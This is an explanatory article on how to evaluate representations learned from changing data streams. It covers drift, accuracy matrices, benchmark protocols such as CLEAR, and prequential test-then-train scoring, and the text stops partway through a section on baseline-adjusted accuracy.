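# Evaluating representations learned from changing data streams

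## What a data stream changes about evaluating a representation

In machine learning, a representation is the vector, or list of numbers, that a trained model produces from an input such as a word, a photograph or a sensor reading. Engineers build search engines, classifiers and other systems on these vectors, so they need a way to tell good ones from bad ones. They usually train the model, stop changing it, and then test its vectors once on labelled data from the same source as the training data.

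The usual test works for a model that learns from a fixed collection of data. It works much less well for a model that learns from a data stream, where examples arrive in order and the model can use each one only once or store only some of them. Card payments, news articles and engine sensor readings arrive this way. A stream may never end, and its contents may change a good deal between January and December. An evaluator therefore has to make choices that the usual test leaves out, starting with when to run it.

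### Encoders, representations and readouts

The encoder is the part of the model that produces the vector. MIT's course notes *Representation Learning* describe it as a function $g$ that takes an input $x$ of $d$ numbers and returns a vector $g(x)$ of $k$ numbers, where $k$ is usually smaller than $d$. One encoder is better than another if its vectors make some later task easier, such as classifying the inputs.

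Word vectors are small enough to check by hand. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, count how often other words occur near a given word in Wikipedia, and treat each row of counts as that word's vector. Three of their rows, cut down to four columns, look like this:

| Word | computer | data | pie | sugar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cherry | 2 | 8 | 442 | 25 |
| strawberry | 0 | 0 | 60 | 19 |
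| digital | 1670 | 1683 | 5 | 4 |

The cosine of two vectors is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. For counts like these, it is near 1 when the vectors point the same way and near 0 when they share little. On these four columns, it is about 0.97 for cherry and strawberry and about 0.02 for cherry and digital. A full count vector has an entry for every word in the vocabulary, often 10,000 to 50,000, and nearly all are zero. Learned methods such as word2vec, which trains a classifier to predict which words occur near one another, typically use 50 to 1,000 numbers instead. The encoder here is little more than a lookup table with one vector per word.

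For images, the encoder is usually a neural network, which passes the picture through a series of layers. Each layer outputs a list of activations, numbers that measure how strongly its learned filters respond to the picture, and these activations serve as the representation. Two photographs of the same dog can differ in nearly every pixel and still give similar activations. The MIT notes distinguish activations from weights, the parameters that training adjusts. The distinction matters on a stream because each update to the weights can change the activations for every input, including those the encoder processed long ago.

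A vector does not perform a task by itself, so the evaluator adds a readout, or probe, which is a small model that turns the vector into an answer. The most common readout is a linear classifier, which computes one score per class, $Wg(x) + b$, and picks the class with the highest score. In *A Mixed Diet Makes DINO An Omnivorous Vision Encoder* (2026), for example, the readout is a single layer that maps the image vector to the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Linear probing judges an encoder by how well such a readout performs while the encoder's weights stay fixed. The intuition, according to Marks, Knott and colleagues (2024) in *A Closer Look at Benchmarking Self-Supervised Pre-training with Image Classification*, is that a representation is good if a linear boundary can separate classes on which the model never trained. The readout is deliberately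 weak because a powerful one might learn the task even from mediocre vectors, making them look better than they are.

### The offline recipe

Offline training means training on a stored corpus, in shuffled order and with as many passes as the budget allows. The evaluation that normally follows has four steps, and *Zero-Flow Encoders* (2026) is a typical case:

1. Train the encoder to the end.
2. Copy it and freeze the copy, so that none of its parameters can change.
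3. Pass a labelled training split through the frozen copy and fit a linear readout to the vectors, choosing $W$ and $b$ to minimise the cross-entropy $-\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \log p(y_i \mid x_i)$, where $p$ is the probability that the readout gives to the correct label.
4. Run an independent test split through the encoder and the readout, and report the share of correct answers.

To reduce the effect of chance, the *Zero-Flow Encoders* researchers repeat the probing five times with different random seeds and report the mean.

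Freezing the encoder makes the score a measure of the representation. If the encoder kept learning during step 3, a good result could come from the original vectors or from the extra training, and we couldn't tell which. *Separating Representation from Reconstruction Enables Scalable Text Encoders* (2026) gives this reason for freezing a text encoder before probing it. A shortcut is to train the readout alongside the encoder and track the readout's accuracy during training. *A Cookbook of Self-Supervised Learning* (2023) says this can be a useful signal but can also mislead, because the encoder keeps changing while the readout learns from it. On a stream, this shortcut is hard to avoid entirely because the encoder is always changing.

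### Learning from a stream

Streaming training updates the model on examples in their order of arrival, without shuffling the whole corpus. The Lamarr Institute's *Learning From Data Streams* (2026) describes the difference as a change of objective. Offline training looks for the model $f$ with the lowest expected loss under one distribution $\Theta$. Streaming training faces a sequence of distributions and looks for a low total:

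$$\min_f \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\Theta_t}\big[\ell(f(x),y)\big]$$

Most of the literature adds constraints on how the model may learn. *Big Data Stream Mining*, a textbook chapter that accompanies the MOA software for stream learning, gives a standard list. A stream algorithm must take one example at a time and inspect it at most once, spend limited time on each, use limited memory, be ready to answer at any moment, and adapt as the data change. *A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning* (Cossu, Giannini and colleagues, 2026) makes the memory limit more exact by requiring memory to grow more slowly than the stream. With text, the vocabulary also has to change as the text comes in, because one can't read the whole corpus first to settle it, as one does offline. Iturra-Bocaz and Bravo-Marquez (2023) had to deal with this when they built *RiverText*, a library for training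 word vectors on streams.

How strictly these constraints apply depends on the application. The microcontrollers in *Towards Stream Learning on Embedded Systems* (2026) impose them, because a learner there may have only kilobytes or a few megabytes of memory. Read and Žliobaitė (2022), in *Learning from Data Streams*, argue that a stream by itself imposes none of them, because it is only a way of delivering data, and a team with enough storage can keep old examples and retrain on them. This seems right, most clearly for what Cossu and colleagues call artificial streams, where the data already exist in full and the model reads them in chunks because there are too many to load at once. An evaluator should therefore write down which limits the application has, because any comparison between models will depend on them.

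Adaptation is necessary because of drift, a change over time in the distribution that generates the data. The joint distribution of inputs $X$ and labels $Y$ factors in two ways, $P(X,Y) = P(Y \mid X)P(X) = P(X \mid Y)P(Y)$, and drift can occur in the inputs, the labels, or the relation between them. *A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation* (Gama, Žliobaitė and colleagues, 2013) illustrates all three with a classifier that picks out relevant articles from a stream of property news for someone looking for an apartment.

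- Drift in the inputs, $P(X)$: the news portal gets a new editor and the writing style changes, but the same kinds of article remain relevant.
- Drift in the labels, $P(Y)$: a crisis brings more articles about dwelling houses and fewer about holiday homes, so a larger share of the stream is relevant.
- Drift in the relation, $P(Y \mid X)$: the reader buys a house and starts looking for a holiday destination, and an article that was relevant last month no longer is.

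Other papers, such as *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), call these covariate shift, label shift and concept drift. The older terms, "virtual" drift for the inputs and "real" drift for the relation, are used less consistently. Cossu and colleagues identify several incompatible definitions of virtual drift, and *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) classifies holiday changes in card spending as real drift and fraudsters' new tactics as virtual drift, though one could argue for the reverse.

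The three kinds also overlap. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) gives the example of a pandemic, which raises the share of people who have a disease and therefore the probability that a patient with given symptoms has it. Suppose a symptom appears in 80% of the sick and 10% of the healthy. If 1% of patients have the disease, a patient with the symptom has about a 7% chance of having it. If 20% of patients have it, the chance is about 67%. The best prediction changes even though the disease produces the same symptoms as before.

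Evaluating a representation under drift depends on which part of the model the drift affects. When the reader of property news buys a house and their interests change, the article vectors can stay the same and only the readout has to change. A new writing style, on the other hand, tests the encoder, which may now place familiar subjects in unfamiliar parts of the vector space. A word's vector can also go out of date. Iturra-Bocaz and Bravo-Marquez cite the word "ukrop", which went from meaning "dill" to meaning "Ukrainian patriot" during the Russian-Ukrainian crisis. A vector learned from earlier text would still place it near the names of other herbs.

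### Four assumptions that a stream breaks

Offline evaluation starts from a finished model, but a streaming model is never finished, so any score describes its weights at one moment. Iturra-Bocaz and Bravo-Marquez point out that the standard tests of word vectors assume training is over. An evaluator can still test a checkpoint, a copy of the model saved at one moment of the stream, but has to decide when and how often to save one. *The Window Dilemma* (2026) mentions public transport use, which differs between workdays and weekends, as an example of recurring drift. On such a stream, a test run every Sunday would miss how the model performs on workdays. Training also changes the vectors, so a readout fitted to the March checkpoint may fail on April's vectors even if April's are better. The evaluator can fit a fresh readout at each checkpoint or let one readout learn along with the encoder,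 but the two choices measure different things.

Random splitting into training and test data rests on another assumption, that the examples are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable. Read and Žliobaitė separate two ways in which streams violate this. Under drift, the examples no longer come from identical distributions. Under temporal dependence, they are not independent, which can happen without drift, as when today's temperature resembles yesterday's. If someone shuffles a year of news and holds out a tenth of it, many of the held-out articles will cover the same events as articles in the training split, and the model will have trained on December's news before its test on January's. The resulting score is weak evidence of how the model would have done in January. Dependence among the labels can inflate a model's score even when the order is right. The MOA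 chapter describes a baseline that ignores the input and repeats the last label; if labels come in runs of ten, it is right nine times out of ten with no representation. So the evaluator has to decide which examples may count as a test of a model that has trained on everything up to now. Testing on each example before training on it respects the order, but the evaluator must still choose how far ahead of the latest training example the test should lie.

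The recipe also needs a test set that stays representative. A fixed test set measures current accuracy only if it resembles the current data, which the MOA chapter calls hard to guarantee in practice. After drift in the inputs, the set contains material that no longer arrives and lacks the new material. After drift in the labels, it has the wrong class proportions. For example, a classifier that is right on 95% of relevant articles and 60% of irrelevant ones has an accuracy of 77.5% on an even mixture and 91.5% on a stream where nine articles in ten are relevant. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) notes that accuracy, precision and $F_1$ all depend on class balance in this way, and that this dependence can set off drift alarms on its own. Drift in the relation between inputs and labels does the most damage, because it makes the stored labels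 wrong. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* gives the example of certain patchy patterns in chest X-rays that were once labelled bacterial pneumonia but might, after 2020, be labelled COVID-19 pneumonia. A model that had adapted to this change would be marked wrong on those images in the old test set.

The evaluator must then choose which data the score should describe. Recent data measure adaptation, which is how well the model does on what the stream delivers now. Earlier data measure retention, which is how well the model still does on what the stream delivered before. Cossu and colleagues stress that retention is not always desirable. Where new data contradict the old, a model should forget the old, and a retention test would reward out-of-date answers. Whichever data the evaluator picks, someone has to decide when to replace, reweight or relabel the test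 examples.

Lastly, a fair comparison of two encoders requires that they learned under the same conditions. Even offline, published scores rest on different readout settings and cannot be compared directly, so Marks and colleagues used one standard set for all the models they compared. On a stream, training conditions can differ in many more ways. Read and Žliobaitė calculate that a learner that updates every $\tau$ steps on a batch of $\ell$ stored examples has used $(\ell/\tau)\cdot t$ examples by time $t$, counting repeats. After a million arrivals, a learner that updates every 100 steps on its last 1,000 examples has used ten million, ten times as many as one that uses each example once, even though both trained on the same stream. The gap widens when a streaming model is compared with an offline reference, a model trained on the same corpus offline. If that corpus covers the whole year,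 the reference has already learned from eleven months of data that had not yet arrived when the streaming model saved its January checkpoint. The evaluator has to decide which conditions to hold equal among examples, passes, memory and computing time, and how much of the corpus the reference may use at each point of comparison.

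## Choosing which data the representation is judged on

A representation learned from a stream may be good on current data, past data, future data or data from outside the stream. Suppose a publisher updates an encoder every day on a stream of news articles. One engineer tests it on this week's articles, another on the archive, a third on articles from the month after the latest update, and a fourth on legal contracts, which the stream never contained. If they used these tests to choose between two encoders, the four could easily disagree without any of them being wrong.

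Performance on current data measures adaptation, performance on past data measures retention, and performance on data that arrive after the model's last update measures forward generalisation. Data from a source the representation never learned from, such as the contracts, show how well it transfers.

### The accuracy matrix

To keep these meanings apart, an evaluator can divide the stream into periods, save a checkpoint at the end of each, and test every checkpoint on held-out data from every period. The scores form the accuracy matrix, in which $R(i,j)$ is the score of the model saved after period $i$ on data from period $j$. *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning* (Lopez-Paz and Ranzato, 2017) defined this matrix for models that learn a sequence of separate tasks, and it also works for a stream, with periods in place of tasks.

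Cells on the diagonal ($i=j$) measure adaptation, cells below it ($j<i$) measure retention, and cells above it ($j>i$) measure forward generalisation. Data from outside the stream belong to no period, so they need their own column. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato suggest testing more than once per task, which gives the matrix more rows than columns and makes each column a learning curve for one test set. With an encoder, every cell scores the encoder and a readout together, so the evaluator should fit the readout by the same rule for every cell.

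Here is an example with invented numbers. Each cell gives the accuracy, in per cent, of model A and then of model B.

| Checkpoint | Period 1 data | Period 2 data | Period 3 data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saved after period 1 | 90 / 84 | 78 / 76 | 54 / 70 |
| Saved after period 2 | 72 / 82 | 90 / 83 | 78 / 76 |
| Saved after period 3 | 56 / 80 | 74 / 81 | 90 / 82 |

Model A learns each period well and quickly loses the earlier ones. Model B changes slowly. Which is better depends on the cells one averages:

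| Cells averaged | What they measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagonal | Adaptation | 90.0 | 83.0 |
| Below the diagonal | Retention | 67.3 | 81.0 |
| One step above the diagonal | The next period only | 78.0 | 76.0 |
| All cells above the diagonal | All later periods | 70.0 | 74.0 |

Even the two ways of scoring future data rank the models differently. Model A is ahead one period after its last update, but after two periods it has dropped to 54% while model B is still at 70%.

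Real results can also depend on which data is used for evaluation. In *EgoAdapt* (2023), an evaluation on first-person video, shuffling each user's stream before training lowered accuracy on incoming footage but raised it from 5% to 15% on footage the model had already processed.

The published names for these averages are unreliable. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato define backward transfer as the change in each earlier period's score between the time the model learned it and the end of the stream:

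$$\text{BWT} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{j=1}^{T-1}\big(R(T,j)-R(j,j)\big)$$

For model A this gives −25 points. *Don't forget, there is more than forgetting* (Díaz-Rodríguez, Filliat and colleagues, 2018) subtracts the same diagonal scores but averages over every checkpoint, because performance along the way matters as well as performance at the end. This gives −22.7. *The CLEAR Benchmark* (Lin, Shi and colleagues, 2022) subtracts nothing and averages the cells below the diagonal, which gives 67.3. Definitions of "forward transfer" vary too. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato use only the next task and subtract the accuracy of an untrained network, whereas Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues average every cell above the diagonal and subtract nothing. Such figures can be compared across papers only if the formulas match.

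Subtracting the diagonal can also favor a model that learned nothing. Such a model has nothing to forget, so its backward transfer is zero, which is better than that of either model in the example. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato avoid this problem by using transfer to compare models with similar average accuracy.

### Some periods are harder than others

A model may score worse on later data because it is out of date or because the later data are harder for any model. Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026), in *Tracking Adaptation Time*, separate the two by dividing a model's score on a later period by the score of the same kind of model trained on that period:

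$$g(t,\tau)=\frac{R(t,\tau)}{R(\tau,\tau)}$$

They cap the ratio at 1. A ratio near 1 means that retraining would have gained little, however low the accuracy itself is.

Their clearest case uses Yearbook, a set of American high-school portraits classified by the sitter's gender. One model scored about 99% on portraits from its own period, around 1970, and 77% on later ones. The ratio of its accuracy to that of models retrained on the later years averaged about 90%, so the retrained models must have averaged only about 86%. By this arithmetic, roughly 13 of the 22 lost points came from harder portraits and 9 from the model's age.

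The correction can also make a model look worse. Iovine and colleagues compared six methods on satellite photographs labelled by land use. The method with the highest score on its own period, 32.8%, scored only 21.3% on later years, and its ratio was 63.4%. Plain fine-tuning, which continues training on each new year's data, scored almost the same on its own period (32.5%) but 27.1% on later years, and its ratio was 75.9%.

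One weakness of the ratio is that it compares each method only with itself. A method that scores 50% on every period gets a perfect 1, while one that scores 80% where retraining would give 90% gets 0.89, although most users would prefer the second method. This may be why a method called Synaptic Intelligence had the best ratio on the satellite images, 80.1%, despite being slightly less accurate than fine-tuning on both current and later years. It is safer to report the ratio next to the raw accuracy, or to measure every method against one shared model. *TiC-LM* (Li, Armandpour and colleagues, 2025) does the latter for language models that learn from 114 monthly collections of web pages. It reports how well each model predicts a month's text relative to a model of the same size trained on data from all the months, so a month of unusually difficult text counts equally against every method.

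### CLEAR: test data first, training data afterwards

Filling the whole matrix requires held-out labelled examples from every period. Lin and colleagues propose a protocol that needs no held-out examples. Their benchmark, CLEAR, consists of photographs uploaded to Flickr between 2004 and 2014, sorted by upload date into eleven equal buckets. Ten of the buckets each have 300 labelled images for each of eleven classes, such as computer, camera and bus. The classes stay the same, but their appearance changes over the decade, as with laptops and phone cameras.

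Under the usual protocol, an evaluator splits each bucket, trains on 70% of it (2,310 images) and tests on the other 30% (990 images). Lin and colleagues' streaming protocol goes as follows:

1. Train the model on all 3,300 labelled images of bucket $i$.
2. Test it on all 3,300 images of bucket $i+1$.
3. Add bucket $i+1$ to the training data, update the model, and test it on bucket $i+2$.

They call the average of these tests next-domain accuracy, which is the mean of the cells one step above the diagonal:

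$$\text{Next-domain accuracy}=\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{i=1}^{N-1}R(i,i+1)$$

Testing on later buckets allows every labelled image to be used for both training and testing, except those in the first and last buckets. The model trains on 43% more images, and each test has more than three times as many. For a model that is right 90% of the time, the larger test set cuts the standard error of one bucket's score from about 0.95 points to 0.52. The test also resembles deployment, where a team trains a model on the data it has and then uses it on later data.

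The drawback is that the model eventually trains on everything, which leaves no held-out past data. The cells on and below the diagonal stay empty, so the protocol can't detect forgetting. Lin and colleagues accept this, arguing that an outdated task may matter less than the present one. That seems reasonable for a photo tagger that only handles new uploads, but it would be a poor argument for a search engine that covers the whole archive.

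They also ran the usual protocol, and the results show how much the choice of test data matters. One method, which keeps some old images and mixes them into later training, scored 77.3% on held-out images from the current bucket and 75.6% on the next one. Under the streaming protocol it scored 78.1% on the next bucket, but those models were trained on more images, so the higher score doesn't show that the drop between buckets has gone away.

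The gap widens with time. Lin and colleagues also pre-trained an encoder on the unlabelled earliest bucket, froze it, and trained linear classifiers on the later ones. The classifier trained on the first labelled bucket scored 90% on that bucket and 82% on the last. Because the encoder never changed, this is evidence of how a classifier on a fixed representation loses accuracy over time, and it can't be assumed to hold for an encoder that keeps learning.

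The length of a period also affects how long after the training data the next period's test data can appear. CLEAR's labelled buckets each cover roughly seven to eleven months, so a test image may have appeared anywhere from a few days to about nine months after the last training image. Shorter periods would make the test easier, so comparisons between benchmarks should account for period length.

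### In-stream and out-of-stream scores

A video encoder can do well on current data without having learned a good general representation. *Learning from One Continuous Video Stream* (Carreira, King and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a room where the lights go off for an hour. A model that keeps updating will learn to predict black pixels, and its predictions will be correct for as long as the room stays dark. It might also learn to find the chair in a scene by looking for the only red object, which will not help in a different house.

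Carreira and colleagues therefore compute two scores. The in-stream score measures adaptation to the video that the model is learning from. At each step the model takes in four frames and predicts an output for a later step, and the evaluator records the score before the weights change. The out-of-stream score measures performance on the same task on a held-out stream of other videos, with learning switched off. Those videos come from the same dataset, so they are not very different from the ones used for learning. Carreira and colleagues average both scores over the whole run, so early improvement counts as well as final performance. They want models to do well on both, partly because a dummy model that never sees the input can get a high in-stream score by exploiting the similarity between successive targets.

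Their experiment on update frequency shows the two scores moving apart. One task was segmentation, in which the model assigns an object class to each pixel of an indoor scene. The score is the overlap between the predicted and true areas divided by the area that either covers, so 1 is perfect. The researchers trained a large vision transformer, a network that splits an image into patches and relates them to one another, and varied how many steps of gradients it accumulated before each change to its weights. These are averages over predictions one and four steps ahead:

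| Steps per update | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-stream score | .457 | .395 | .302 | .232 |
| Out-of-stream score | .251 | .272 | .280 | .274 |

Updating every 64 steps instead of every step cut the in-stream score by almost half. The out-of-stream score rose from .251 to a peak of .280 at 16 steps and was .274 at 64. An evaluator who saw only the in-stream score would choose the model that updates at every step, which scored the worst of the four on other videos.

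The explanation is that neighbouring frames are similar. Carreira and colleagues found strong correlations between the gradients from consecutive steps, which were absent in shuffled video. Frequent updates therefore push the weights repeatedly in the direction that suits the current scene, and the model becomes strongly biased towards the objects in it. This helps while the camera stays in the same room, but on a clip from another room, the frequently updated models output objects that were not there. Accumulating gradients for longer averages them over more of the stream and updates the weights fewer times on each scene, so the model adapts less and generalises better.

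A model that updates rarely makes few learning steps, which probably explains why the out-of-stream score stopped rising once the interval passed 16 steps. The best interval depended on the task. When the same network predicted future frames of first-person video, its out-of-stream error kept falling, from .076 at one step per update to .044 at 64, while its in-stream error rose from .035 to .047.

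### Tests from elsewhere can miss drift

A test on data from elsewhere doesn't replace one on future data. *TiC-CLIP* (Garg, Farajtabar and colleagues, 2023) compared OpenAI's CLIP models, trained on data up to 2020, with OpenCLIP models trained on more recent web data. CLIP trains an image encoder and a text encoder to give matching pictures and captions similar vectors. OpenAI's models did about 8% worse than the newer ones at matching images and captions from 2021–2022. On the standard robustness tests, which use altered or unusual versions of ImageNet photographs, they looked slightly better.

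The gap was wider for captions that mentioned COVID-19, but on images from Flickr the two groups of models were about equally robust. On a classification test with ImageNet's classes, the difference averaged about 1% but was about 4% for motor vehicles. An evaluator who relied on the ImageNet tests would have had no reason to update the older encoder, and one who looked only at the average over classes would have had little reason to.

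### Strong today, weaker later

Practitioners often need to know whether the encoder that does best today will still do best after a year without updates. Holzinger and Colletti (2026) tested this in *Drift Happens* with accuracy matrices for 21 image models on Yearbook and at least 19 text models on each of two other datasets. For each period, they trained a model on all data up to that point and tested it on every period. They reserved 30% of each period for testing, which let them score past as well as future data but left fewer training examples than CLEAR's protocol does. They defined decay as the difference between the average accuracy on the diagonal and the average above it.

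On Yearbook, which they cut into 104 yearly periods from 1905 to 2013, the models with the highest accuracy in their own year lost most afterwards. In the following selection, "frozen" means that only a linear readout learned from the portraits:

| Model | Own year (%) | Later years (%) | Decay (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-M, a convolutional network | 92 | 78.4 | 13.9 |
| CNN-L, a larger one | 93 | 79.0 | 13.7 |
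| ConvNeXt-S, frozen pre-trained encoder | 80 | 70.6 | 9.2 |
| DINOv3-S, frozen pre-trained encoder | 66 | 57.9 | 7.9 |
| MLP-S, a network with no built-in notion of space | 69 | 62.3 | 7.1 |

Holzinger and Colletti's explanation is that convolutional networks are good at finding small, local details that separate the classes sharply in a given period, and that these details are the first to lose their meaning as hairstyles, clothing and image quality change. Cruder features separate the classes less well but depend less on the year. This is plausible, but the experiment measures decay without isolating the features responsible. The researchers also note that model size is mixed up with architecture, since the smallest networks of several families decayed less than the larger versions.

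Holzinger and Colletti conclude that the model that tests best when training ends will often hold up worst in use. This is true if holding up means losing little accuracy over time, but the convolutional networks were still the most accurate on later years, almost 17 points ahead of the steadiest model. A team choosing an encoder for those years should have picked one of them. Decay alone favours models that start with low accuracy because they have less to lose, which is also why backward transfer favours models that learned little.

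Decay also depends on when training stopped. CNN-L trained on portraits up to 1944 scored 97.1% on that year and 80.2% on later ones. When trained on portraits up to 1978, it scored 85.9% on that year and 91.4% on later ones. The 1978 portraits were apparently harder than the later ones, and decay doesn't correct for differences in difficulty.

On Amazon reviews, where the task was to predict the star rating, the ranking did reverse for models trained on the earliest data. When both were trained only on the first half of 2014, a recurrent network, which reads a review word by word, had an error of .790 on that half-year, against .836 for a simple network that averages the word vectors. On later reviews, the recurrent network's error rose to 1.073 and the simple network's to .972. Averaged over all the training cut-offs, though, the recurrent network still had the lower error, .797 against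 .848. On the third dataset, scientific abstracts sorted by subject, the model families that learned from the data performed almost equally at the start and declined by similar amounts.

All of these models were trained on the whole history so far and then no longer updated, so the results show how a model performs as its training data gets older. A streaming model that keeps updating has a shorter gap between its last training example and the data it has to handle.

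### Matching the data to the claim

The test data should depend on what the evaluator wants to claim. To show that a model keeps up with its stream, the evaluator should test it on data that arrive after its latest update, over a period about as long as the gap between updates in use. Labelling, training and release take time, as Lin and colleagues point out, so a score on the diagonal is usually too high. A model updated daily should be tested on the next day's data, and an encoder that a company replaces once a year should be tested on data from the whole following year.

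To test a claim that a model can go a long time without updates, the evaluator should follow one row of the matrix to the right and find where the score becomes unacceptable. Iovine and colleagues define the stability horizon as the longest gap at which the model still has at least a chosen share of the accuracy of a model retrained on the later period. For fine-tuning on the satellite images, the average horizon was 5.1 years, with the share set at 60% and a test window that ended after six years. A team that could tolerate losing only a tenth of the accuracy would get a shorter horizon from the same matrix.

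To test a claim about retention, an evaluator should choose past data that users still need and whose labels are still correct. In the *TiC-LM* experiments, Li and colleagues mixed old web pages into each month's training, a technique called replay. Replay was essential for maintaining performance on older general web pages. It also helped on mathematics questions and on the documentation of NumPy, a long-established programming library, but could hurt on Stack Overflow questions and on the documentation of PyTorch, a fast-changing library. Replay can therefore look helpful or harmful depending on which of these an evaluator picks.

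To support a claim that an encoder is good for general use, researchers need to test it on data from several sources outside the stream and on recent data from the stream, because the CLIP results show that an encoder can do well on outside data while it goes out of date.

When an application needs more than one kind of data, the evaluator can weight the cells by how often each kind will come up. Suppose the two invented models will serve a search engine, and a share $w$ of the queries concerns current data while the rest concern past data. Model A's expected accuracy is $90w+67.3(1-w)$ and model B's is $83w+81(1-w)$, so model A is better if more than about two-thirds of the queries concern current data ($w$ above about 0.66). It is best to settle the weights before seeing the scores, because the weights can change the ranking. Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues combined accuracy, forgetting,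 memory and computing cost into one number for five training methods. With equal weights, training with no protection against forgetting scored .514 and elastic weight consolidation scored .489. When they gave accuracy 40% of the weight, the order reversed, with scores of .553 and .645 respectively.

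## Testing each example before training on it

Under CLEAR's streaming protocol, the evaluator tests the model on each new bucket of photographs before training on it. Prequential evaluation, also called test-then-train, applies the same procedure to each example. The name is short for "predictive sequential", and the idea goes back to the statistician Philip Dawid in 1984. According to Haug, Tramountani and Kasneci (2022), in *Standardized Evaluation of Machine Learning Methods for Evolving Data Streams*, prequential evaluation is now the most common way to evaluate models on streams.

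### The procedure

Let $f_t$ be the model after it has trained on the first $t$ examples. For each new example, the evaluator does the following:

1. Pass the input $x_t$ to the current model $f_{t-1}$, which here means the encoder and its readout together, and record the prediction.
2. Obtain the label $y_t$ and set $a_t$ to 1 if the prediction was right and to 0 if it was wrong.
3. Update the running score.
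4. Train the model on $(x_t, y_t)$, which gives $f_t$.

The running score is the mean of all the results so far, known as online accuracy:

$$A_t=\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t}a_i=\frac{(t-1)A_{t-1}+a_t}{t}$$

The right-hand form uses only the previous mean and the count, so the evaluator can discard each example after using it. With neural networks, the evaluator usually applies the same steps to mini-batches. The model predicts a whole batch, the evaluator scores the predictions, and then the model trains on the batch. Other losses can replace $a_t$. For example, summing the log-loss gives the prequential code length, which measures how quickly a classifier learns.

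The method needs no held-out set, because the model is always tested on examples it has not yet trained on. The test data also change with the stream, so nobody has to decide when to replace them. Haug and colleagues criticise the alternative, testing on a held-out set at intervals, because it gives only snapshots of performance. In the accuracy matrix from the previous section, online accuracy corresponds to the cells one step above the diagonal, with periods as short as a single example or batch.

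### Forgetting old scores

Each $a_t$ in the running mean comes from a different model, and the earliest models had hardly trained, so the mean is usually lower than the current model's accuracy while the model is improving. After a drift, the mean can be much too high. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time for 100,000 examples and then drops to 50%. After another 1,000 examples, its online accuracy is still 89.6%, and the mean falls to 80% only after about 33,000 examples at the new level.

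This happens on real data too. In *Rethinking Streaming Machine Learning Evaluation*, Shankar, Herman and Parameswaran trained a model on New York taxi rides from January 2020 to predict whether a passenger would tip more than 10% of the fare, and tracked its accuracy without updating the model. Accuracy over the latest seven days fell clearly when the pandemic began, but the cumulative average barely moved.

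There are two standard ways to make the score forget. A sliding window averages only the last $w$ results:

$$A_w(t)=\frac{1}{w}\sum_{i=t-w+1}^{t}a_i$$

A fading factor $\alpha$, slightly below 1, gives each result a little less weight every time a new one comes in:

$$A_\alpha(t)=\frac{S_t}{N_t},\qquad S_t=a_t+\alpha S_{t-1},\qquad N_t=1+\alpha N_{t-1},\qquad S_0=N_0=0$$

With $\alpha=0.999$, a result that is 1,000 examples old counts for 37% as much as the newest one. The fading average stores two numbers and changes smoothly, while the window has to store $w$ results and its curve can jump when a burst of old errors drops out. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* gives an effective sample size of $(1+\alpha)/(1-\alpha)$ for the fading average. This is 1,999 for $\alpha=0.999$, so the average is about as steady as a window of 2,000 if the results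 are independent.

Choosing $w$ or $\alpha$ means trading the precision of the estimate against how quickly it responds to drift. Gama, Sebastião and Rodrigues (2012), in *On evaluating stream learning algorithms*, calculate that a window of 1,000 independent results estimates accuracy to within about 3 percentage points at worst, and a window of 10,000 to within 1 point. To compare how fast different averages reveal drift, they trained two versions of a decision tree on four artificial streams, each with a sudden change, and monitored the error rate with a standard alarm that goes off when the rate climbs well above its earlier average. When the alarm used the mean over the whole history, it missed the change in seven of the eight cases and needed almost 20,000 examples in the eighth. When it used a fading factor of 0.997, it went off in every run, after an average of 486 to 3,632 examples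 depending on the case. Slower forgetting delayed the alarm, and on one stream, raising the factor to 0.9994 increased the delay from 2,155 to 6,103 examples.

Short windows can contain no examples of a rare class. A class that makes up one example in a thousand is missing from a window of 1,000 about 37% of the time. Its recall, the share of its examples that the model identifies, is then zero divided by zero. Some software reports this as 0 or 1, which causes jumps in the curve that don't reflect any change in the model.

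Evaluators should always report the window or factor and check which convention their software follows. Gama and colleagues' $\alpha$ multiplies the old results, so it is close to 1. Other authors use $\alpha$ for the weight of the new result, so their 0.01 corresponds to Gama and colleagues' 0.99. Such details can matter a lot. Haug and colleagues collected the accuracies that five papers reported for the same decision-tree method on a dataset of forest types, and the figures ranged from 66.8% to 80.3%.

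### How well a rule can do without the input

As the first section noted, a rule that repeats the last label is right about 90% of the time when labels come in runs of ten. In a toy stream of this kind, with 100 equally common classes and a random class for each run, always guessing the same class would score 1%. Shuffling the stream would lower the repeat-last-label rule's score to 1% as well, without changing any image or its label.

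Many standard streams have this property. Žliobaitė, Bifet and colleagues (2014), in *Evaluation methods and decision theory for classification of streaming data*, measured it on four of them. The table gives the accuracy, in per cent, of always predicting the most common label and of repeating the last one:

| Stream | Most common label | Last label |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity: is the price above or below its 24-hour average? | 58 | 85 |
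| Forest type of neighbouring plots of land | 49 | 95 |
| Network traffic: normal, or which kind of attack? | 56 | 99 |
| Ozone: is today a high-ozone day? | 97 | 95 |

The electricity stream has a new example every half hour, labelled by whether the price is above its daily average. A price above the average at noon will usually still be above it at 12:30. Žliobaitė and colleagues looked up 18 published accuracies on this stream from methods designed to adapt to drift. Only six were higher than 85.3%, the accuracy of always predicting the previous label.

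The order of examples in a dataset can also differ between copies. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) found that predicting the previous example's label scored 43% on the original version of one benchmark and 75% on the version distributed with MOA. The researchers could not tell whether someone had added the dependence between consecutive labels on purpose.

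One remedy is to put the accuracy $p$ on a scale where repeating the last label, with accuracy $p_{per}$, scores 0 and a perfect classifier scores 1. Žliobaitė and colleagues call this the Kappa-Temporal statistic:

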